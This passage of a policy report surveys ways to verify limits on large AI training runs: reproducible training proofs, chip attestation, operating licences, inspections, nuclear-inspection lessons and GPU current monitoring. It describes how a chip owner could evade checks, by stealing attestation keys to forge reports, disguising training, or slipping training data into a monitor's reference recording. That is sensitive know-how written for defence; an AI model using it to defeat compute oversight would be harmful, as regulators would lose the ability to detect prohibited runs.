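All of these methods need a tolerance, because rounding makes two chips given the same work return slightly different numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 + 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. GPUs split large sums among thousands of threads, and different models of GPU split them differently.

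Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, made the trainer's and auditor's results identical even when they use different chips. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences. Occasionally a value lies so close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers that one chip rounds up and the other rounds down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor follows the log in these close cases when repeating the run.

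They trained ResNet-50 from scratch and briefly fine-tuned GPT-2 on Shakespeare. They tried every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti, as trainer and auditor, and the final weights were identical in every case. With their unoptimised prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The auditor needed the log for only 20 to 25 roundings per step, a few in every hundred million.

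If rerunning the training gives identical results, the trainer and the auditor can compare hashes of their checkpoints instead of the weights. Each puts the hashes into a Merkle tree. If the two root hashes differ, they search down the tree for the first checkpoint on which they disagree. For the 2,780 hourly checkpoints of the prohibited run, this would take about 12 comparisons. A judge then repeats only the short stretch after the last checkpoint on which both agree, to see who is wrong. Srivastava and colleagues adapted this "verification game" from a 2019 proposal for blockchains. This method protects an honest trainer from a false accusation as well as exposing a dishonest one.

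The judge has little to do, but the auditor has to repeat the entire run. This is practical for a company that suspects its contractor of cheating, but not for a verifier that wants to check every large run. In a trusted cluster, the rounding log could still let the verifier re-run a segment and expect an exact match.

The method's computing and storage requirements may also rise steeply on frontier runs. A developer who trains in 16-bit arithmetic would have to calculate in 32 bits and round, which cuts an A100's peak speed to a sixteenth. The logs for ResNet-50 took up 96 megabytes per step, slightly more than the 92-megabyte model itself, and about 7.5 terabytes for the full run.

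Srivastava and colleagues report that their method needs 140 times less storage than Proof-of-Learning for GPT-2, but that comparison assumes Proof-of-Learning saves a checkpoint at every step. With one checkpoint per pass over the data, the frequency Jia and colleagues found workable, Proof-of-Learning would need less storage than the logs in Srivastava's method.

It may be simpler to repeat the work on the same type of chip. Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights each time they repeated a run on one GPU model with the same software and deterministic settings. Three years earlier, Jia and colleagues' deterministic runs had drifted far apart, perhaps because of differences in software or hardware. If the newer result holds in general, it is a good reason to equip a trusted cluster with every type of chip that provers use. But Srivastava and colleagues tested only small runs and left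 training across many GPUs to future work. On thousands of chips, the order in which gradients arrive and are added is another source of differences.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A cryptographic proof would remove the need for a trusted cluster, a guarded building, a trusted auditor or an agreed tolerance. The prover would publish a short proof that it had followed the training procedure, and anyone could check it without seeing the data or the weights.

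The obstacle is the computation needed to produce the proof. In 2023, Garg and colleagues generated one for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. One pass over about 262,000 examples took 72 seconds and produced 350 megabytes of proof. Srivastava and colleagues ran the same task with their own method in seven seconds, including the audit.

In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues presented Kaizen, a zero-knowledge protocol for neural networks. Srivastava and colleagues report that Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove one training step of a simplified VGG-11, an image network, with 10 million weights and a batch of 16 images. The proof was only 1.36 megabytes. Their own method took six seconds for a comparable step. At Kaizen's speed, proving a single pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take 48 days, and proving 100 passes, the number Srivastava and colleagues used for ResNet-50,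 would take 13 years.

### How far these methods are from a frontier run

The table compares the largest models in these experiments with GPT-3 and its 175 billion weights.

| Method | Largest model tested | Weights | GPT-3 is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Learning (Jia and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | 23 million | 7,600 |
| Memorisation scores (Choi and colleagues) | Pythia | 1 billion | 175 |
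| Memorisation tests plus re-running (Choi and colleagues) | GPT-2 | 124 million | 1,400 |
| Exact replication (Srivastava and colleagues) | GPT-2 | 117 million | 1,500 |
| Zero-knowledge proof (Kaizen) | Simplified VGG-11 | 10 million | 17,500 |

The gap in computation is much wider. At six operations per weight per token, Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run took about 6.6 × 10^18 operations. By the earlier extrapolation, a leading run in 2026 would take about 6.6 × 10^26, or 100 million times as many. Srivastava and colleagues' work on GPT-2 took about 8 × 10^14 operations, which an H100 at Shavit's rate would finish in less than a second.

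Model size is a bigger obstacle for some of these methods than for others. The memorisation tests take a roughly constant share of the original computation, and the effect they rely on gets stronger as models grow. The computation needed to re-run segments also grows in proportion to the original run, although someone has to build a trusted cluster big enough to hold the model. Exact replication depends on how thousands of chips behave together, which these experiments did not measure. Zero-knowledge proofs would have to become many orders of magnitude faster.

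To narrow the gap, Shavit proposed that a willing developer publish hashed transcripts of its large runs and help another company check them. This would measure the reproduction error on a real cluster, which would have to be the starting point for any tolerance set in a treaty. It would not show that the developer had trained nothing else.

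## The hardware features the proposals said were missing

Checking a training transcript is pointless if the chip's log is false, so schemes for verifying training depend on what the chip's hardware can do. The proposals from 2020 to January 2024 differed on how much of the necessary hardware was already on sale. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues found no secure enclaves on AI chips and asked for security features in general terms, while later proposals were more specific.

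### A device that broadcasts a hash

Mittelsteadt wanted inspectors to be able to check which program a weapon runs. In his example, they have to confirm that a drone cannot use force without a human decision. The parties agree on which subsystems matter to this rule, such as the one that releases weapons, and open only these "verification zones" to inspection. Inspectors assume that everything else, the "quarantine zone", may contain AI. A checkpoint, a short program that filters the instructions entering a verification zone, shows inspectors where orders can come from.

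An inspection shows only what the code was that day. Mittelsteadt therefore proposes that the inspector keep a hash of the approved code. He also suggests fitting the drone with a "hashing device", which he calls theoretical, to occasionally hash the code again and broadcast the result. To convince a suspicious observer, the device would need a secret key and a nonce, as in remote attestation. It would also have to hash the code the drone is running, not an untouched copy the owner keeps to pass the check. On an H100, measured boot and signed reports do most of this.

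Mittelsteadt also proposed a monitor that picks up changes in the faint radiation electronics emit as they run code. Gargiulo and Kulp's current probe, which detects training from a GPU's power use, uses a similar idea. Mittelsteadt doubted that existing military systems could easily accommodate verification zones and checkpoints, and expected states to introduce them gradually as they built new systems.

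### Shavit's footnote

Shavit listed most of his hardware requirements in a footnote. Several are standard features of a hardware security module, a small protected processor for keys and cryptography. The chip must check and attest its firmware, refuse to revert to older versions, and be able to sign, authenticate and encrypt messages. To take snapshots, the firmware must also be able to interrupt the chip, read its memory and run code on its main processors.

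The firmware needs the chip's main processors to hash memory quickly. If a small security processor hashed one gigabyte a second, hashing an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory would freeze the chip for 80 seconds. Shavit expects hashing to add little overhead as long as the firmware can use the chip's full processing power.

Encryption would matter on rented chips because a snapshot goes to the host computer, which belongs to the cloud company. Unless the firmware encrypted the snapshot first, the company would receive the customer's weights.

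The log also needs protected storage. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which came out of a workshop in August 2024, the storage that ordinary chips use for their configuration nearly meets this need. But a verifier would want stricter security, and the chip would have to rewrite the storage more often.

Shavit also wants each chip to have an ID that the factory burns in and nobody can change. An inspector would check that the ID matches that of the chip selected in the random sample, which confirms that the owner has presented the right chip and has not secretly resold it. The ID would also link the chip to its owner in a directory that provers and verifiers trust. To build the directory, a group of governments would monitor the production lines at advanced factories, follow each silicon wafer through cutting and packaging, and record the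 final owner and any resale. If wafers or chips went missing, whoever last held them would be responsible.

The root of trust has to resist side-channel attacks, in which an attacker works out a secret key from traces such as the power the chip draws while using the key.

### Open designs and Caliptra

A distrustful government would also want to know that the root of trust has no back door. Shavit recommends open-source designs that the government can inspect, such as Google's OpenTitan project and Caliptra, which Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD had agreed to integrate into their chips.

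That agreement is stronger evidence of intent than of adoption. The H100 uses NVIDIA's own root of trust, and in 2026 Gu and colleagues still had to work out for themselves how it operates. A chip could also contain Caliptra and still have other security processors that outsiders cannot examine.

Even if a chip's design were fully open, a government would have to check that the factory had followed it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to do this, finds that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends combining several. The workshop paper points out that malicious circuits are becoming easier to hide as chips grow more complex.

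### Chips that lack the features

In Shavit's proposal, the host CPU does the logging for chips without attestation. It has to stay permanently attached to the chip, because the owner could otherwise move the chip to a server that does no logging. The workshop paper describes a related defence called component pairing, in which parts check each other's identifiers and work only with the parts they were paired with. It cites November 2023 reports of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres, which shows that owners rebuild such hardware when it is profitable.

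Shavit concedes that it may be impossible to retrofit older chips that lack these features. These chips, together with less efficient training on consumer hardware, set a minimum size for the runs that a verifier can reliably detect. That minimum could be high, since 100,000 unmonitored A100s running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic could perform 10^26 operations in 37 days. Shavit expects older chips to matter less as newer ones become faster.

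### The CNAS security module

Ten months after Shavit's paper, Aarne, Fist and Withers judged in a CNAS report that chips on sale already had much of the required functionality. They thought moderate development effort could probably supply what AI chips still lacked, except strong protection against physical attack, which they considered the main technical challenge.

The proposed design centres on a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module checks that the chip has valid, up-to-date firmware and software and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence. If any check fails, the module stops the chip from working.

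Anti-rollback protection does not help if the owner never installs an update that fixes a flaw. With the CNAS module, the chip would stop working until the owner installed the update.

The module supports two policies:

- **Verification** lets users prove facts about a training run by means of a trusted execution environment.
- **Operating licences** provide a penalty. The manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews a key that the chip needs to run, and can withhold it if the owner smuggled the chip or refuses a legally required check.

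Aarne and colleagues insist that neither policy requires secret monitoring or a back door. The Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s, did have a back door that let government agencies listen to calls. According to the workshop paper, concerns about privacy and security weaknesses kept the chip from being widely adopted.

### Three settings and a timetable

Aarne and colleagues warn that commercial versions of these features are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical possession of the chip. How much more protection a chip needs depends on which of their three settings it is in.

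Today's commercial security may be enough in a minimally adversarial setting, such as when the chips belong to a company with little reason to cheat. A covertly adversarial owner will allow inspections in order to appear compliant, so it could be enough for tampering to leave marks that inspectors can see. An openly adversarial owner may refuse inspections, and the chip then has to resist tampering on its own.

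Under the CNAS plan, chipmakers could first use a firmware update to add an early form of operating licence to exported chips, as an extra precaution for countries with a high risk of smuggling. They would then make tampering evident, and in later generations of chips they would work towards preventing it altogether.

CNAS estimated that adequate hardware security would take leading firms 18 months to four years if they made it a priority. If they had started in January 2024, they would have finished between mid-2025 and January 2028. If the new chips then took another four years to spread, they would be in wide use between mid-2029 and January 2032. A later start would push all these dates back.

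To encourage chipmakers to add security features, CNAS proposed "advance export market commitments". The Commerce Department would promise chipmakers better access to foreign markets, for instance by easing licensing for lower-risk customers in China, if they built in specified features. This would cost the government no money, and chipmakers would value the offer because export controls reduce their sales. CNAS also recommended a public prize for finding security flaws in current AI chips.

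### RAND's use of existing counters

A RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues, also from January 2024, looked for ways to adapt features that the H100 already has. According to the summary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the chip counts operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Extra logic could compare these counts with a licensed maximum. Under RAND's offline licensing scheme, a GPU with an expired licence would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance. At that speed, the prohibited 116-day run in the earlier example would take almost 32 years. RAND compares the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that controls access to features of Intel's processors.

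RAND also proposed a "fixed set", in which chips could exchange data at high speed only within a group authorised in advance. This would limit the size of a training cluster without anyone needing to know what the chips compute.

### What chips had in 2023 and have now

The table lists the main features requested in these proposals. The last two columns describe NVIDIA's chips because NVIDIA leads the market. Other makers' chips may differ. The last column is based on NVIDIA's documentation from 2025 and 2026 and on the studies of its chips discussed in earlier sections. "Unclear" means that NVIDIA's public attestation documents do not settle the question.

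| Feature | Who asked for it | In 2023 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware and remote attestation | Brundage and colleagues, Shavit, CNAS | Yes on the H100, but not on many older chips | Yes on Hopper and Blackwell |
| Refusal of outdated firmware | Shavit, CNAS | Unclear | Unclear, but attestation shows the version |
| Signing and encrypting messages | Shavit | Yes on the H100 | Yes, and Blackwell also encrypts links between GPUs |
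| A permanent ID and secret key for each chip | Shavit | Yes on the H100 | Yes |
| A trusted execution environment on the AI chip | Brundage and colleagues, CNAS | Yes, for one H100 | Yes, for eight GPUs in a server, or 72 in a Rubin rack according to NVIDIA |
| Firmware that logs memory for a verifier | Shavit | No | No |
| Log storage that only firmware can write to | Shavit | Similar storage, but no log | Similar storage, but no log |
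| A root of trust with an open design | Shavit | Caliptra promised | Caliptra's design is public, but NVIDIA's own security processors are not |
| A counter of operations that the owner can't reset | RAND | No, the owner can reset the counters | No |
| A module that stops a chip without a licence | CNAS, RAND | No | No |
| Keys that are safe from an owner who opens the chip | Shavit, CNAS | No | Not demonstrated |

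Most of the features that have arrived are ones that cloud customers also want. A bank that rents GPUs wants proof that its data is safe, but it has no use for firmware that reports its training runs to a regulator. Shavit expected this overlap and suggested that government purchasing rules could encourage it. The remaining features have no obvious commercial buyer, so they probably depend on a law, a treaty or a subsidy.

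### From firmware locks to guarantee processors

Two later proposals show designers becoming more cautious about relying on firmware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) concluded that a firmware update could add offline licensing to existing chips within a year if they have certain "relatively common" security features. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warned that a sophisticated physical attack could defeat a firmware lock by targeting a single point of failure. It proposed building thousands of small security blocks into the chip, each checking separately for a valid licence.

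Each block controls circuitry that the chip needs and holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block shuts off that circuitry and the chip begins to produce errors. A new licence signed by the regulator restores the allowance. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion.

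Licences of this kind would also let the regulator work out the most compute an owner could have used, even if the owner reported nothing. Suppose each licence allows one H100 to perform 10^21 operations, which takes about 11.6 days at full speed. The prohibited run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 chips would need ten licences per chip, or 100,000 in total. But the regulator would not know from the licences alone whether the chips had trained one model, many or none.

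Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would let a chip enforce and report on more complicated rules. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding them to AI accelerators as a basis for international agreements. Two of its four authors worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body. The design puts a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that protects both from tampering. This processor monitors the instructions and data going in and out of the AI chip and checks them against the agreed rules.

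Because the guarantee processor observes the traffic directly, it could in principle count operations without counting any twice, hash the training data, and record how the weights moved between chips. If it accounted for all of a chip's computing capacity, it could also support a claim that the chip did *not* do something, which no boot report can do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes the aim as verifiable claims about a chip's past and future behaviour. Claims about the future are possible because the processor could block work that breaks a rule.

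Petrie and colleagues recommend an open design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra for the guarantee processor. They also propose letting several governments share control, so that an operating licence might need approval from all or most of them. It would be hard to persuade China to accept a chip controlled only by the United States as a verification tool.

The guarantee processor has to handle all of the AI chip's traffic, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how much this would slow training. The processor is also a single point of failure. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) predicted that a concerted effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed the design as having no working prototype. The prediction depended on such an effort being made, so the lack of a prototype does not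 show that the design is unworkable. Petrie and colleagues expected early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules.

### Counters, meters and clocks

The workshop paper breaks the problem into smaller parts, including cryptographic modules, trusted execution environments, secure memory, meters, counters that can only go up, clocks, and protection against tampering. Most of these already exist in ordinary computers, but they were designed to counter other threats.

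Today's performance counters help engineers find faults and improve speed, and the user can reset them. A secure meter would have to be outside the user's control and able to hold very large numbers. An H100 performing 10^15 operations a second would fill a 64-bit counter in just over five hours, after which an ordinary counter would start again from zero. The meter therefore has to be wider than 64 bits or count in larger units, such as billions of operations.

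To keep the total through a restart, the chip could write it to flash memory, but this is slow, and frequent writing wears the memory out. Saving the total every second would take 31.5 million writes a year, compared with 8,760 for hourly saves. But with hourly saves, an owner could cut the power just before each save and erase nearly an hour of work from the total, or up to 3.6 × 10^18 operations per chip. The workshop paper suggests adding a capacitor that stores enough energy for one last save when the power is cut.

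It also mentions rounding the total up whenever the chip starts. If the chip saved the total hourly and added a full hour's operations at each start, the owner would gain nothing by cutting the power. But an honest owner who restarted the chip ten times would have ten extra hours of operations added to the total.

Licences need a counter as well, so that nobody can use one twice. The chip could burn one fuse for each licence it activates, which is practical because there would be few licences. A clock would stop owners from saving up licences and using them all at once.

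The workshop paper suggests that a cryptography module and secure meters could be enough for counting operations, without a full trusted execution environment, whose extra encryption might slow AI work unacceptably. It leaves open how much of the chip a monitor needs access to. Performance counters might be enough to recognise training, or the monitor might need to read the chip's memory, as Shavit's firmware does. More access increases the risk of leaking secrets and gives an attacker more openings.

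In a December working paper, CNAS (2024) also used the term hardware-enabled mechanisms. It stressed that these mechanisms can be undesirable as well as desirable, and cited Apple's Secure Enclave as a reliable one that puts the customer's security and privacy first.

### The feasibility ratings of April 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, rates 20 monitoring, verification and enforcement mechanisms on a scale from mechanisms that governments could use now to speculative ones.

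| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud companies' billing records, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Chip registries, software that estimates a chip's location |
| Requires R&D | Secure operation counts, workload attestation, proof of training, guarantee processors, off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that need several governments' approval, limits on links between chips |

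Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature. Recognising training from a chip's activity is a partial exception. He rates it as usable now if the operator cooperates, but a treaty cannot assume that. He also warns that chip production may stop being concentrated in a few countries before the missing hardware is developed and widely deployed.

For counting operations, Ansari compares three designs: security blocks spread across the chip, a guarantee processor in an enclosure, and the counters that chips already have. The blocks provide redundancy, but each one is physically exposed. The existing counters are the cheapest but the weakest against a determined cheat, because firmware interfaces give access to them. He suggests adapting them for domestic regulation, where companies are more likely to cooperate, and developing guarantee processors for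 agreements between states.

Ansari based the ratings on published work and chose the more cautious figure where sources disagreed. The ratings would not reflect progress that a chipmaker has kept secret, and they can lag behind products. For example, his statement that GPU trusted execution environments cover only one chip is outdated. The low ratings for operation counters and logging firmware are better supported, since Kimpson and colleagues also reported in 2026 that attested monitoring firmware did not yet exist.

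### What American chip-security bills require

The main American bill in this area, the Chip Security Act, targets smuggling. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the text, which would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips before they are exported. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, another provision would require chipmakers to report credible information about diverted chips. Neither provision covers the number of operations, the weights or the training data.

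A chip can help prove its location by answering a signed challenge from a server in a known place. If the server gets the answer 10 milliseconds after sending the challenge, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The owner can make the chip look further away by delaying the answer, but can't make the answer arrive sooner. To fake a nearby location, the owner would have to copy the chip's secret key to a machine closer to the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

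However, the bill might not lead to any new hardware, because companies could also comply through inspections of their facilities or sworn statements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. NVIDIA has not confirmed this, and Foster acknowledges that the company put nothing in writing.

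If chipmakers chose signed location checks, the checks would help a verifier keep its list of exported chips up to date. The quoted text does not cover chips that stay in the United States, so a foreign government checking American companies would gain little.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, along with two bills on chip exports and chipmaking equipment. The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) still described a push to get stricter export controls into the defence bill.

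The bill directs the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse, which could in principle include checks on what chips compute. The bill would not let anyone switch off a smuggled chip. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips and make each chip verify its licence before connecting. This requirement resembles the CNAS operating licence, but it would still control who may use a chip and not what they train on it.

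## When the chip's owner can open the chip

Operating licences, location checks, memory logs and operation counters all depend on a secret key inside the chip. Under a rule on AI training, the chip's owner has the strongest motive to extract that key.

Chipmakers built attestation for cloud customers. A cloud company has little reason to attack its own servers, since it would lose its customers if they found out. A developer or state that wants to hide a training run is a greater threat because it has a motive to attack the chips, keeps them in its own building for years, and can practise on spare ones. This is the covertly adversarial setting that CNAS described.

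### What a stolen key can sign

The signature on an attestation report proves only that whoever produced it had the chip's secret key. If the operator of the prohibited cluster in the earlier example extracts the key from one of its H100s, it can write a report on an ordinary computer, fill in the approved firmware hashes, add the verifier's nonce and sign. The report passes every check, because the operator signed it after receiving the challenge and NVIDIA issued the certificates for that chip. NVIDIA could revoke the certificates, but only if somebody noticed the theft.

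A stolen key also lets the operator forge claims that go beyond the boot report. When a training program runs in a TEE, the CPU signs its operation count, so an operator with a stolen CPU key could report 10^24 operations for a run of 10^26. With the key of a chip that logs its memory, the operator could sign hashes of weights from a small, legal model.

The number of keys the operator must steal depends on the verifier's records. If the verifier accepts a report from any genuine H100, the operator can sign reports for all 10,000 chips in the cluster with one stolen key. If the verifier has a list of declared chips and expects a different identity from each, the operator needs 10,000 keys, and stealing that many would take much longer and leave much more evidence.

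Shavit concedes that on-chip measures may not restrain a well-resourced prover, although they may deter most others. According to him, hardware security specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine both its attestation and its protection against running unsigned firmware.

In 2025 academic researchers demonstrated physical attacks on current trusted execution environments from Intel and AMD. Both companies replied that they had not designed the products to withstand such attacks. That may be a reasonable limit for a cloud service in a guarded building, but anyone verifying compliance with training rules has to plan for an owner who attacks its own hardware.

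*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper, gives other reasons for doubt, drawn from published research and 18 expert interviews. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel Trusted Platform Module with a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and roots of trust. But manufacturers can improve their security. Hackers often got around the iPhone's boot protections in the early and mid-2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose owners haven't updated them for several years.

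A flaw in the silicon usually lasts for the life of the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, by the RAND paper's estimate.

### What an inspector looks for

Shavit relies on inspections of randomly chosen chips to make up for this weakness. He argues that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection. Tamper-evident packaging would make the damage easier to see. It shows permanent marks if someone opens it, so it does not have to keep the owner out.

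An inspection has three parts:

1. The inspector compares the chip's serial number with the one the verifier asked for.
2. The inspector reads the weight hashes in the chip's log, which the verifier will compare with the prover's training transcripts.
3. The inspector checks that nobody has physically tampered with the logging mechanisms, including the one that makes the chip reject unsigned firmware.

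The inspector can visit the data centre, which saves money if several of the chosen chips are there. Alternatively, the owner can send the server to a neutral site after taking out sensitive parts such as storage drives. Shavit expects the neutral site to appeal to owners who do not want foreign inspectors in the building.

To hide a run, the prover would have to remove the snapshots from every chip that took part, without knowing which chips the verifier will pick. A single chip with signs of tampering would expose the run.

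In the earlier PaLM example, 987 of the prover's 100,000 chips took part in the run, and the verifier inspected 245 chips a month for a 90 per cent chance of catching it. If the prover tampered with all 987 and inspectors always recognised tampering, 233 inspections a month would give the same chance. Fewer are needed because every tampered chip has marks, while a few of the 987 would have logged no snapshot if left untouched. The verifier would need 466 inspections a month if inspectors recognised tampering only half the time, and 2,332 if they recognised it one time in ten.

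The plan therefore depends on a detection rate that Shavit does not estimate. He suggests that companies practise inspections with nonprofits and governments, which could help measure that rate. The practice inspections would need to include chips that skilled attackers had altered and repaired, since a state would try to hide its tampering.

Cankaya is more pessimistic in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from MIRI's technical governance team. Cankaya sees seals as a useful extra layer but considers full assurance against a highly capable attacker unlikely in the near future, if ever. An attacker can practice on a replica in secret until the method works reliably. Cankaya would therefore have cameras, sensors or guards watch the verification equipment continuously.

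### The list of chips and the factory

Random inspection works only if the verifier picks from a complete list of the prover's chips. A prover with 10,000 unlisted H100s could do the prohibited run on those and pass every inspection of the others. The RAND paper cites an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023, so 10,000 chips would be about one in 400 of that year's shipments.

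The chip inspections would also test Shavit's directory of chip owners, because an owner who had secretly sold a chip could not present it for inspection. If a prover reported a large number of chips lost or destroyed beyond recognition, the verifier would investigate. Governments could look for new chip factories by tracking sales of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

Chips already in use are harder to trace. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors could later find out where many of them are and who owns them, then track random samples until the chips are destroyed. Small buyers might be exempt. Shavit would also exempt individuals who own data-centre chips, if they hold only a small fraction of the total.

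A chip on the list could have left the factory with a hidden weakness. Shavit mentions that a powerful state might attack the supply chain to switch off or fake the logging undetected, but he treats a full solution as beyond the scope of his paper. Cankaya cites researchers who made a malicious circuit by changing only the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. The components and layout stayed the same, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Nuclear arms control specialists have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, but according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

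Secretly changing a commercial chip would still be hard to organise. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told the RAND researchers that altering an existing design normally needs several approvals, leaves a paper trail and becomes known to many people in the company. These obstacles would help more against a single corrupt employee than against a government that had the company's cooperation.

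### What nuclear inspections suggest

According to Baker, the strongest widely used systems for verifying nuclear agreements have no known major failures. The evidence is limited, because states have made few known attempts at serious cheating under these systems and some violations may have stayed secret.

The older inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on declared sites and missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. Part of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was in buildings next to sites that inspectors visited, and other governments learned how advanced it was only after the Gulf War of 1991.

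Baker reports several explanations experts have given for this gap. The negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret sites, thought most states could not build a complete nuclear fuel industry, and considered wider access politically unacceptable. They also knew of no good method for finding undeclared facilities. After Iraq, dozens of states signed additional agreements that gave inspectors more information and let them visit suspicious locations. The notice period for some inspections fell from 24 hours to two.

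An AI agreement that covered only chips in a registry would have the same gap. The verifier would also need a right to visit suspected data centres and a way to find out where to look. In three of the four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities, intelligence tips were the main or only reason it started investigating.

Inspectors also have to avoid learning too much. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on each other's missiles without seeing their design, because the host put soft covers over them. Hosts also escorted inspectors and checked their equipment. A chip inspection could use these practices, but Baker notes that nuclear inspectors have never had to detect cheating from limited access to source code, computer hardware or AI models.

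Enriching uranium to weapons grade scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, but a training run has no obvious equivalent. On the other hand, advanced chips come from far fewer places than uranium does. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres for very large training runs would cost less than nuclear inspections or about the same, counting both the inspectors and the disruption to the facilities.

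Nuclear inspections are also slow. For 2021, the IAEA reported that it was still evaluating whether undeclared activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with the stronger agreements. The prohibited cluster could finish its run in only 116 days at full speed.

Baker recommends starting with a limited system that has room to grow. The IAEA first inspected research reactors, then all declared nuclear facilities, and only later looked for secret ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they allowed them for long-range missiles, where more was at stake.

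### Measuring a GPU's supply current

Instead of trying to make the chip trustworthy, the verifier can monitor it from outside with equipment the verifier controls. Because these sensors don't rely on the chip's signatures, a stolen key doesn't help the owner defeat them.

As described earlier, Gargiulo and Kulp trained a classifier on power measurements of permitted and prohibited work. Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne used a different method in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, dated 24 November 2026. The operator declares what the GPU will do, the verifier records the current the GPU draws during that work, and a model later flags any current that does not resemble those recordings. The verifier needs no examples of prohibited training to build the model.

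Kimpson clamped a current probe around a power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work in 62 runs. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The prohibited work was training, both in the open and disguised in five ways:

- alternating training with inference in short slots
- running training as a second process alongside inference
- making the timing of the training steps irregular
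- padding the training steps
- lowering the GPU's power limit

The software cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each one with 25 features, such as how the current fluctuated. It fitted a model only to windows of declared work. The model scored how unusual each new window looked and flagged those that scored above a threshold. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 per cent of windows from separate recordings of declared work scored above it.

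The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training under all five disguises. He then ran it as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked suspicious. It detected all 188 episodes of training he had hidden between stretches of inference, typically within three seconds of the start. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

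One false alarm in 8.8 hours is good for a single GPU, but at the same rate, 10,000 GPUs would give inspectors about 27,000 false alarms a day. The true rate is also uncertain, because less than half an hour of the declared work in that test was inference and the rest was idle time.

### How the reference recording can fail

The method works only as well as its recording of declared work, which the verifier has to make on the operator's own chip. If the recording omits something the operator declared, the problem is usually obvious. When Kimpson used only recordings of the GPU generating answers, the monitor signalled an alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the GPU was idle.

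The monitor can also fail without the verifier noticing. The recordings that set the threshold contained 340 windows, or about 28 minutes. Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training. Training then made up just over 5 per cent of the set, and since the threshold is the score that 5 per cent of windows exceed, it rose into the range of training scores. The monitor no longer caught any of the hidden run that most resembled declared work. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

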